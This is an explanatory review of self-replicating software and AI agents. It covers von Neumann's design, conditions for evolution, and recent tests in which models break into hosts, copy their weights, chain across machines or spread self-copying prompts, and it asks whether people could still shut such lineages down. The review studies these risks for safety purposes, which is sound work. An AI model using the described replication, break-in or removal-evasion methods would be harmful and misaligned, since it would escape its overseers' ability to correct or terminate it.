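# Self-replicating software, natural selection and the limits of termination

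## Self-replicating software and the conditions for evolution

Self-replicating software produces copies of itself. It is almost as old as the electronic computer. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, the Norwegian-Italian researcher Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments with self-copying numbers at Princeton in 1953. Computer viruses and worms came later. Recently, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have also copied themselves, so far mostly in tests. Much of the current interest is in whether such software could evolve by natural selection, as living things do, and whether people could then still control it or shut it down.

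### What counts as self-replication

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes self-replication as the process by which something makes a similar or identical copy of itself. A replicator is anything that causes this, and the word covers programs that do quite different things.

The simplest self-replicating program is a quine, which outputs its own source code. A quine replicates only in a limited sense, because its output is just text until someone saves it and runs it. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, and those copies run when a person starts the program or opens the file. A worm spreads from machine to machine without a person's involvement, and each machine that runs a copy is a host.

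An AI agent that installs a copy of itself on another machine behaves much like a worm, but what it copies can vary. A weight-based replicator copies its model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. An API-based replicator copies only its instructions, memory and tools, and continues to rent the model from a provider.

Schmidgall would define self-replication more narrowly. He doubts that a "neural network quine", a network that learns to output its own weights, truly replicates, because an outside program has to train it and load the result into a second network. Applied strictly, that standard would also cast doubt on whether worms replicate, since they rely on the host's operating system to write files and start programs. Every replicator depends on something in its surroundings. It is more useful to ask what it depends on, because someone may be able to withhold it.

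For evolution to occur, copies must also be able to replicate. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched three billion random programs for replicators in Avida, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processor time. Many of the programs they found could divide once, but the two resulting offspring could do nothing further. Only programs whose offspring could also replicate counted as self-replicators, which left 170.

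### Von Neumann's design

By 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann had outlined the classic account of how a machine can copy itself and pass on changes. Copying alone did not interest him much, since a growing crystal does something similar. He wanted machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" because he hoped that successive generations could become more complex and solve harder problems.

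The obstacle is a regress. A machine that builds its offspring from a plan must carry the plan, and so must its offspring. If the plan has to describe everything in the machine, it has to describe itself, its description of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann left the plan out of the plan. His machine has a builder A, a copier B and a controller C, together with a tape. Write Φ(X) for a tape that describes machine X. The parent is then A+B+C carrying the tape Φ(A+B+C), which describes the three units but not the tape. It reproduces as follows:

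1. The builder reads the tape as instructions and assembles a new A+B+C.
2. The copier duplicates the tape mark by mark, without interpreting it.
3. The controller, which coordinates both steps, puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and sets it going.

The offspring is A+B+C carrying Φ(A+B+C), identical to its parent, so it can reproduce in turn. Without the copier, the line would end after one generation because the builder would produce a machine with no tape.

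Inheritance comes from the copying step. Suppose the machine has an extra part D with some other job, so that the tape is Φ(A+B+C+D), and the copier makes an error in the description of D. The offspring looks normal because the builder worked from the parent's correct tape, but it carries the altered tape. When it reproduces, its builder makes an altered part D′. Its copier does not interpret the tape, so it copies the error as faithfully as the rest, and every later generation has D′. Binghamton University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* illustrate this one-generation delay.

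Damage to the machine's body, by contrast, is not inherited. If D breaks in the parent, the builder still gives the offspring a working D, because the description on the tape is intact. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) formally requires that offspring inherit random changes to the tape but not random changes to the machine. Von Neumann's own machine is so far only conjectured to meet this requirement, partly because he never specified every grid cell in the design.

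Living cells use the same arrangement. As *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) points out, DNA is both a physical structure that the cell copies and a source of instructions that the cell reads. Similarly, the processor executes an ordinary program file as instructions, while the operating system can copy the file as a string of bytes, regardless of what they mean. Any change saved to the file therefore passes to the next copy, whether it helps, harms or does nothing. A change held only in a running copy's working memory disappears when that copy stops.

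### Three conditions and three programs

Natural selection needs more than heritable change. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements to three conditions, which apply to anything that reproduces:

- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences.
- **Differences in fitness:** some variants leave more descendants than others in a given environment.

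A little algebra shows how much each condition depends on the others. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes a population of AI agents with three quantities: qᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to variant i, wᵢ is the average number of offspring that a parent of that variant leaves, and Qᵢⱼ is the fraction of those offspring that belong to variant j. The expected share of variant j one generation later is then

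q′ⱼ = (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ Qᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ)

The w terms carry selection and the Q terms carry inheritance.

If all copies of a worm are identical, there is only one variant, and its share of the population stays at 1. Some copies will leave many more descendants than others because they land on well-connected hosts, but this advantage doesn't come from the copy itself, and its descendants don't inherit it. Such a worm can spread across the world without changing. Occasional copying errors need not alter this, since an error may just break the program. LaBar and colleagues describe the extreme case as an isolated peak, a replicator that any possible mutation would stop from replicating.

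A program that disguises each copy at random has plenty of variation. It may well have differences in fitness too, since some disguises will get past a scanner that catches others. But it lacks inheritance if it draws each disguise without regard to the parent's. Qᵢⱼ is then the same for every parent and can be written Qⱼ, so the fitness terms cancel, leaving q′ⱼ = Qⱼ. How common a disguise is in the next generation depends only on the random draw, not on how well the disguise worked. The program may be hard to detect, but it doesn't get better at hiding over generations.

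Now suppose each copy inherits its parent's settings, with an occasional random alteration, and some settings lead to more descendants than others. Of the three programs, only this one can adapt. When inheritance is close to perfect, the equation becomes roughly q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ ÷ w̄, where w̄ is the average fitness, and any variant that beats the average becomes more common. For example, if one copy in a thousand carries a change that gives it 10 per cent more descendants than the others, and the advantage lasts, its descendants make up just over half the population after 73 generations and more than 99.9 per cent after 150. The change spreads even if nobody notices that it is useful. If it had made no difference to the number of descendants, its share would only have drifted up and down by chance.

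Schmidgall demonstrated the difference on a small scale in 2021. He wrote a program that trained a neural network to reproduce the program's own text, then saved the result and ran it. In the first version every copy was exact, which, as he noted, ruled out evolution. In the second version each program left two offspring, with random changes to the network's size and to its learning rate, the number that sets how large a correction the network makes at each training step. At most 16 programs could run at once. When a new one exceeded that limit, a supervising program shut down the oldest, so programs that learned slowly might be shut down before they finished copying. The initial programs took 175 seconds on average to produce a copy. Over the lifespan of 500 competing programs the average fell to 41 seconds, although nothing in the set-up scored the programs or picked out the fast ones.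 However, only a few numerical settings could mutate, and the basic method of learning and copying did not change.

That limitation is common. Barricelli's earliest self-copying numbers also underwent heritable mutation and adapted to their surroundings, but then settled into a stable state. He complained that they would never become anything more complex than plain numbers. Lewontin's conditions are enough for a population to adapt, but they do not ensure that it keeps adapting or that its members become generally more capable.

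### Breeders and ecosystems

The conditions also don't specify what determines which copies multiply. This question is central to *Evolvable AI*, an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, much as a farmer decides which cattle to breed. In their ecosystem scenario, variants spread in an open environment through their own success at surviving and copying themselves, and human control erodes.

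In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a central program scores the candidates, selects among them in synchronised rounds and keeps the population size constant. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contrasts this with populations of self-replicators, in which those that survive longer tend to copy themselves more often, numbers rise and fall with births and deaths, and the population can die out.

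Present-day AI development largely resembles breeding. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, since developers can copy models, models vary, and some variants are more likely than others to be used again. That is fair, but it is generally people who choose which models to reuse. Similarly, a worm whose author keeps releasing improved versions gets better over the years because the author does the selecting.

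Selective breeding does not guarantee that the breeder stays in control. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the PNAS article, Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect the farmers' control over breeding. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might affect the developers' control over how those systems reproduce.

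Nor is the boundary between the scenarios sharp. Customers who abandon one AI agent for another are making human choices, yet none of them may intend, or even know about, the overall effect on which agents proliferate. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction but argue that regulators cannot use it until someone makes it measurable. They would examine an AI system for five properties:

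- whether it can create new instances of itself autonomously;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next;
- whether it has some means of varying them;
- whether anything in its surroundings, such as rewards, market performance or the need to evade removal, favours some variants over others;
- whether it has access to an outside environment, for example through cloud computing or a web browser.

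The first four items are roughly replication plus Lewontin's conditions. Access to the outside world has more to do with whether the system could escape the breeder's control. Rana and Singh condense the list into one question: "Can this system become a lineage?" A lineage is a founding copy and all its descendants.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of self-replicating AI often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that software can copy itself, that it can evolve, and that nobody can stop it.

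Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and AI agents have now done so in tests. One working copy that can make another is enough to show that a program can replicate itself.

Showing that software evolves takes more evidence than showing that it copies itself. Even in Avida, where programs usually evolve readily, about 3 per cent of the 170 replicators that LaBar and colleagues found failed to double their fitness in 1,000 generations of mutation and competition. Cadotte notes that for AI agents at large in the world, researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. A record of agents making copies, even copies that differ, would not be enough. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), proponents of the evolvable AI thesis, acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry*, their answer to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, that the self-copying seen so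 far in AI systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they believe it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Termination means permanently stopping one copy of a program or, in the harder case, every copy. Whether people can do this depends on how quickly new copies appear, how quickly people find and remove them, and whether any survive where people can't reach them. Evolution could change all three, but even a worm that never changes may spread faster than people can remove it. Schmidgall's programs did evolve, but he could have stopped them all by switching off the computer.

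## How programs and AI agents copy themselves

Schmidgall's programs evolved without ever leaving his computer, so each one could reproduce by saving a file and running it. A program that spreads between machines has more to do. For Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined how an AI model might manage it on cheap household devices. They divide the process into five steps, which volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article, describes roughly as follows:

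1. Find another machine on the network.
2. Gain the ability to run code on it.
3. Transfer the payload, meaning the files that the copy needs.
4. Start the model on the new machine, so that it can perform inference (produce output).
5. Repeat the process from there.

The list also fits a conventional worm, though the fourth step takes almost no effort when the payload is a small program. With an AI model, copying often fails at this step. The fifth step separates replication from remote installation. If a technician installs a program on a thousand machines from one office, the program hasn't replicated.

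### What each kind of replicator needs

A conventional worm carries little more than the code for finding other machines, entering them and doing what its author wants there. It can copy itself only to a host that has a weakness the author anticipated and a processor that can run the program, because it cannot work out another way in. Among such hosts it can spread very quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that conventional malware can start work on a new host within seconds and that a worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

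In 2016, the Mirai malware hijacked home routers and internet-connected cameras to form a botnet, a network of compromised machines that attackers control. These devices used several kinds of processor. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, points out in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had to do some work for each new kind, at the very least recompiling the program for it.

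AI could loosen this limit without itself being copied, because people can use it to write better conventional worms. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of breaking in. Its survey and risk model suggest that worms that destroy or corrupt data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year.

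A weight-based replicator needs much more data. It must carry or obtain its weights, the software that runs them, its instructions, and a harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and carries out its commands. The weights take up most of the space. Their size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the storage for each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each is 54 gigabytes and takes 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts the file to 13.5 gigabytes and the transfer to 18 minutes, usually with some loss of quality.

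The new host needs enough memory for the model and a fast enough processor, generally a graphics processing unit (GPU) for larger models. Copying also fails if the transfer breaks off, the disk fills up, or the agent cannot get the supporting software to work. If the model is open-weight (its developer has published the weights), a copy can download the weights from a public repository instead of receiving them from its parent. That makes copying easier, but the replicator then depends on a repository whose operator can remove the files.

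An API-based replicator avoids nearly all of this. The files that define such an agent can total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of those 54 gigabytes. They can run on almost any computer with an internet connection because the model runs on the provider's machines. But each copy needs access to the model, which someone has to pay for. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a scenario in which the replicator steals people's login details and uses their accounts.

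A model's provider can cut off any account it identifies as a replicator's, and if it withdraws the model, every copy that relies on it stops working. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) mainly tested open-weight models for this reason, noting in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that if OpenAI shut down the server for one of its models, both the original agent and its replica would stop. A provider may not want to withdraw a model that has millions of legitimate users, in which case it would have to tell the replicator's accounts from everyone else's before cutting them off.

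Text can also copy itself without carrying a program or a model. Many AI assistants read incoming messages or stored documents before they answer, and they sometimes treat the text in them as instructions. Text that leads an assistant to repeat it in a message or document can then spread to another assistant that reads it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which Cohen and colleagues spread a self-copying prompt between AI applications through the documents that the applications retrieved.

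Text of this kind depends entirely on assistants to copy it. An assistant has to retrieve the text, follow it, reproduce it accurately enough for it to work again, and have a way to pass it to another assistant. If an assistant summarises the text instead of repeating it, the copying may stop there.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the combined ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges. Some researchers have since tested each component of copying separately, while others have asked an agent to do the whole job.

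Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute took the first approach in 2025. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, extracting model weights, getting a copy running on new hardware, and keeping it there for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly.

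According to the AI Security Institute, models did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, such as navigating a cloud provider's interface. They struggled to install copies on new hardware and to keep access to it. In one of the harder tasks, an agent had to deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy was then tested on whether it could do the same.

High scores on components can also be misleading. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, but a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has about a 52 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A replicator has to complete every step in the same run. With eight steps and a 90 per cent chance of completing each, it would succeed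 43 per cent of the time. The institute therefore did not claim that success on every component would guarantee replication from start to finish.

In a December 2024 study, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to replicate. The models produced working copies in 50 and 90 per cent of ten trials, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. In March 2025 the team extended the work to 32 AI systems, combining different models with a general-purpose harness, and gave each system ten trials. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but not how to do it. It had to get access to the target device, transfer the files, start the model and start the agent program. A trial succeeded if both the model and the agent program ran on the target and responded to queries.

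Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion, and only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, succeeded. Some attempts also succeeded on targets with missing software, restricted network access or too little disk space.

The two studies tested different things, so this result does not contradict RepliBench. Pan and colleagues gave their agents a target they were allowed to use, a virtual machine with basic software already installed. The agents did not have to break in, rent computing power or extract protected weights. The remaining work was mostly ordinary system administration: copying files, installing software and fixing errors. The trials showed that many open-weight models could do this work when told to. Pan and colleagues argue, reasonably,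 that a replica with the same functions as the original could also replicate, but they counted a trial as a success whether or not the replica ever did.

### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues, at the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, required their agents to gain access themselves. Their report of May 2026 describes more than 1,000 experiments. In the standard set-up, an agent ran in one isolated environment and a website with a planted weakness ran in another. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the target, obtain login details and install a full copy of the model and its harness. For open-weight models, the agent that broke in handed the copying to a second agent, which started with an empty working memory. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

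The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Including the refusals changes some of them considerably:

| Model | Model installed | Runs | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
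| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but the results are less useful for predicting how an unmodified model would respond to the same request. Still, refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that almost any published strategy for removing a model's safeguards works.

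The Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more trouble copying themselves than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of its runs without a refusal, but the second agent found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained control in 36 per cent and never produced a working copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, gained control in 81 per cent and produced one in 13 per cent. This is partly because the targets were easy to break into, each with one simple weakness and no further defences.

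The most widely quoted result, 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, is the rate at which Opus installed a copy of another model, Qwen, rather than itself. Opus couldn't copy itself because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on servers that the agent had no access to. Air and colleagues intended the result as a rough upper estimate of what open-weight models will manage as they catch up. The comparison with these models isn't exact, because the Claude and GPT agents used a different harness and did the whole job in one session.

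The trend within each company's models is more informative, since all the models attempted the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 33 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. One expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* identifies this trend as the new part of the study.

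Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. In the first version, they saved the state of a successful replica and used it to start the next round against a different target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of second-round runs and 6 per cent of third-round runs. In another version, the replicas had to continue without the researchers restarting them. The same model produced a working replica in 2 of 32 of these runs.

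The researchers also ran a chain of self-replication across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, transferred its weights and harness, passed on the original prompt and launched the new copy, which then attacked the third machine. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

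This is the clearest demonstration so far of an AI agent spreading like a worm. The agent copied its weights and instructions to another host, and two successive copies did the same. But the demonstration doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. If each hop had the one-in-three chance that this model had in the standard test, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also chosen each target in advance and supplied machines with data-centre GPUs, so the agents did not have to search for targets or suitable hardware.

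Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared test environments like these to "soft jelly". He thought the research valuable but expected a far less alarming outcome on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The isolated test machines had no defenders. The size of the payload supports his view, because an intruder that sends tens of gigabytes to a web server gives defenders an obvious event to look for.

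### A worm that shares a model

Researchers at the University of Toronto tested an AI-driven worm on a larger, deliberately vulnerable network of 33 hosts. Their preprint, published on 2 June 2026, was then under peer review. According to The Hacker News (2026), the worm used an open-weight model to examine each machine and devise an attack for it, and could use newly published security advisories while running. Over 15 isolated runs, it found on average 31.3 vulnerabilities and took privileged control of 23.1 hosts, which is 70 per cent of the network and roughly three-quarters of the hosts it targeted.

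The worm's agent worked in a loop, in which it proposed a plan, checked it against what it had already tried, acted, summarised the result and judged its progress. The researchers withheld other parts of the design from the public version. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports success rates of about 80 per cent for detecting vulnerabilities and 53 per cent for exploiting them.

The worm falls between the two main kinds of AI replicator. Its model needs a GPU, which many machines on the network lacked. According to CleverHans, the Toronto laboratory behind the work, these weaker hosts send their reasoning requests to GPU machines that the worm has already compromised. A copy on a weaker host therefore resembles an API-based replicator, but its model runs on another victim's machine rather than a company's, so no provider can close its account. Defenders could still leave the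 weaker hosts without a model by finding and disconnecting the GPU machines.

Unlike Palisade's chain, the worm had a whole network to move through and could skip any host it couldn't break into. It was also slow, with each run lasting seven days, and it left plenty of evidence. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Forrester, points out that modern security controls could detect activity like the worm's many failed break-in attempts. The experiment measured how well the worm could move through a vulnerable network. Measuring how far it could get before someone noticed would require a defended network.

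### Cheap hardware and a large model

To find out whether a replicator could do without data-centre hardware altogether, Zhou and Freeman tested the fourth step, getting a model running, separately from the full sequence. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, including small single-board computers, Apple computers, a gaming PC and specialised data-centre chips. The model worked out the set-up for itself, whereas Mirai's developers had to do comparable work by hand for each new type of processor.

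Running a model on the cheapest devices was much harder. The researchers used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had no more than 4 gigabytes of memory. Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with about 26 billion parameters, was too large for any one box, so they split it across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes.

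An agent that has to reason its way through installation needs far more text than that. Anthropic used the measured speeds and the number of tokens used in the set-up tests to estimate that preparing inference on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the Gemma model. A botnet of two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but according to Tom's Hardware their combined output would match that of only about 40 H100s, which are previous-generation data-centre GPUs.

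The replication test used eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud, all accessible without authentication. An agent had to spread from one device to the next, transfer the files and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't make useful requests.

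However, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each emulated device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices, so it ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman write that GLM-5.2 and stronger models "are capable of end to end replication" in their simplified evaluations. That is true of the sequence of steps, but the model installed on the devices was not the one that carried out the steps, and no small model completed the sequence alone.

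Anthropic expects this gap to close soon. It projects that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's present ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. The projection relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Pan and colleagues provide some support for using general ability in this way, since they found that replication appeared only above a certain general score. But a general index does not directly measure how reliably a small model completes a long series of steps, which is where the small models failed. Canal, who broadly agrees that the risk is coming, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

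The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the simplified tests removed some security steps, and Bailey called the break-in trivial. The missing security matters less for some cheap TV boxes, which leave the factory with a similar entrance open. Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, exploited boxes of this kind. A replicator would find it harder to send multi-gigabyte files to them and, if it split a model across several, to keep up constant traffic between them. Both would be conspicuous on a home connection. Anthropic has not shown a replicator spreading between real consumer devices.

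### Whether the tests show self-replication

Bailey also told Engadget that the framing of Anthropic's experiments is "somewhat of a misnomer", because an internet worm puts an exact copy of its code on each new machine and starts it there, whereas Anthropic split a model between machines. He expects a real AI botnet to be more like a dropper, a small program that gets a foothold on a device and then installs other code. Most infected machines would hold only a coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

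A model split across several boxes could still replicate. If 15 boxes that jointly run a model could take over another 15 and start the same model there, the group would have reproduced even though no single box held a complete copy. Anthropic did not demonstrate this. It ran one model across the boxes and used a second, externally hosted model to spread a third between emulated devices. Pan and colleagues define replication as producing a separate, running copy with the same functionality as the original, and by that standard Bailey is right about the GLM-5.2 test. Opus 4.6 installing Qwen does not meet the standard, but Palisade's three-hop chain does.

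If every host has a complete copy of the replicator, defenders who remove one copy leave the others able to continue. A network of droppers could be larger and spread faster because most of its members carry so little, but those members would be of limited use if defenders cut them off from the machines that run the model.

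## How copies come to differ and what they inherit

In Palisade's chain across four countries, every copy ran the same weights and harness from the same prompt. A lineage like that can spread but can't adapt, because its members don't differ. Differences can arise by accident, through copying errors, or on purpose, when a program changes its own files before copying them. Accidental changes are rare in software and usually harmful. Deliberate changes are much more likely to be useful, and an AI agent can make many kinds that a conventional worm can't.

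### Copying errors

Computers copy files almost perfectly. Network and storage systems attach check values to the data, and if a value doesn't match, they correct the error or send the data again. If an error gets through, copies made from the damaged file inherit it.

A random change to ordinary code usually breaks it. Programming languages have strict rules, and different parts of a program must use exactly the same names for things, so one wrong character can stop the whole program. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, observed this in a small language model that replicates by writing out its own 1,791-byte program from memory, with frequent errors. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 43 of the 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained wrong characters, and none of them could reproduce. In one, the name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model",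 so the program saved the new model under a name that the next step did not look for.

Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which are notes in a program that the computer skips. Errors there did no harm. In one offspring the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its children inherited the error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children. But changes to comments don't affect what a program does, and a program can adapt only if some changes alter its behaviour without breaking it.

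A large model can tolerate small changes in more places in its weights than in its code. Compressing a model to fit a smaller host slightly alters nearly all its weights, yet the model usually still works. Copies made from the compressed file inherit the alterations.

Random changes break some kinds of code more easily than others. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. The programs mutated at random and interacted in pairs, and some that could copy themselves emerged, though nobody had written one. Random changes have a realistic chance of producing something that works in machine code this short, but a far smaller chance in a long program written in a language such as Python.

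### The error threshold

A replicator can tolerate only so many copying errors, even when some mutants still work. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for self-copying molecules in 1971, and the same reasoning applies to programs. Suppose the best version of a replicator is L instructions long and makes σ times as many copies as its mutants do, and each instruction has a probability u of changing during copying.

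The probability that a copy has no errors is (1 − u)ᴸ, or roughly e^(−uL) when u is small. For every copy that a mutant makes, the best version therefore makes about σe^(−uL) exact copies of itself. If this number is above 1, the best version persists. If it is below 1, the mutants gradually replace it, even though it is still the fastest copier. Requiring σe^(−uL) > 1 and taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

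L < (ln σ) ÷ u

A replicator that copies itself ten times as fast as its mutants (σ = 10) and gets one instruction in a thousand wrong (u = 0.001) must be shorter than about 2,300 instructions, since ln 10 is about 2.3, or it will disappear from the population. Mutants can outnumber it even when it is well below that length. If no mutant ever reverts to the original, the original settles at about 30 per cent of the population when it is 1,000 instructions long and 4 per cent when it is 2,000.

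More accurate copying raises the limit much more than a larger copying advantage does. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to about 4,600 instructions, while cutting u to a tenth of its value raises it tenfold. With one error in a trillion instructions, a program could have up to 2.3 trillion instructions, so the threshold doesn't constrain software that copies itself as an ordinary file. Such software makes too few copying errors to supply useful variation.

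The formula assumes a very large population in which all mutants copy equally well, and L includes only the instructions where an error matters. A small population can lose its best version by chance even well below the threshold.

### A program that trains its offspring

A language model that copies its weights file exactly produces no variation, so Hintze tested three other methods of reproduction. One relies on a genome, a text that the model uses much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape:

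1. The parent receives a fixed prompt and writes out its genome, which is a computer program.
2. A sandbox, an isolated environment, runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the genome's text.
3. The sandbox gives the trained offspring the same prompt, and the offspring writes out a genome of its own.

The model samples each character from the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally produces a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. The sandbox stops offspring from copying their parent's weights, so anything they inherit must come through the genome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome.

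Because errors in the code were fatal, Hintze added 48 comment lines that act as genes. Together they determine five settings, including the network's width and learning rate. An error in one of these lines can change a setting without breaking the program. He deliberately began with a poor copier, and only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring received an exact copy of its genome.

A population of 100 then competed. Each member received the same amount of computing, used part of it to train itself and used the rest to produce offspring. They were not scored in any other way. After 16 generations the share of exact copies had risen to 92 per cent, mostly because of two mutations, one that made the network wider and one that raised its learning rate. All 88 working replicators in the last generation had inherited both. The population had nearly failed early on, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 members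 worked.

A variant gains nothing in the long run from producing many copies if those copies can't replicate. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents according to how little computation they used to replicate. A mutant with ruined genes used very little because it barely trained its network. It took 99 of the 100 places as a parent in generation 17, but its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

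So far the replicators had only become better at copying. To test whether they could adapt to another task, Hintze added a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple simulated player that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. He also changed the training code so that offspring varied in about four of these letters while the rest of the genome stayed mostly intact. At each step, the sandbox scored 20 offspring and continued with the best one that could still reproduce. After 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU, the player performed perfectly. An outside program chose each parent, so this was breeding, but the replicator itself produced the variation.

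Parts of the genome decayed when selection did not act on them. One lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines holding them had mutated, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. In the block-catching lineage, even the code that varied the letters mutated, and that code could no longer produce three of its original 12 letters.

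### Mutating weights and teaching a child

In Hintze's second method, the offspring inherits the weights themselves. The parent writes out a program that copies its weights file and makes small random changes to some of the weights. Copying takes little computation because the offspring needs no training. The program also contains a table for the block-catching task, and parents with better tables have more offspring.

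Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, one in 10,000, about one of a model's 10,761 weights changed per copy. The working replicators improved at the task from 50 per cent to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent, then stalled. At the highest rate most populations died out in what biologists call a mutational meltdown, because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

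The same weights produced both the table and the copying program, and code took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes the model wrote, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the code. Twelve of the populations at the highest mutation rate survived, but only because they had stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had commented out the instruction that altered the weights, so the program copied them exactly.

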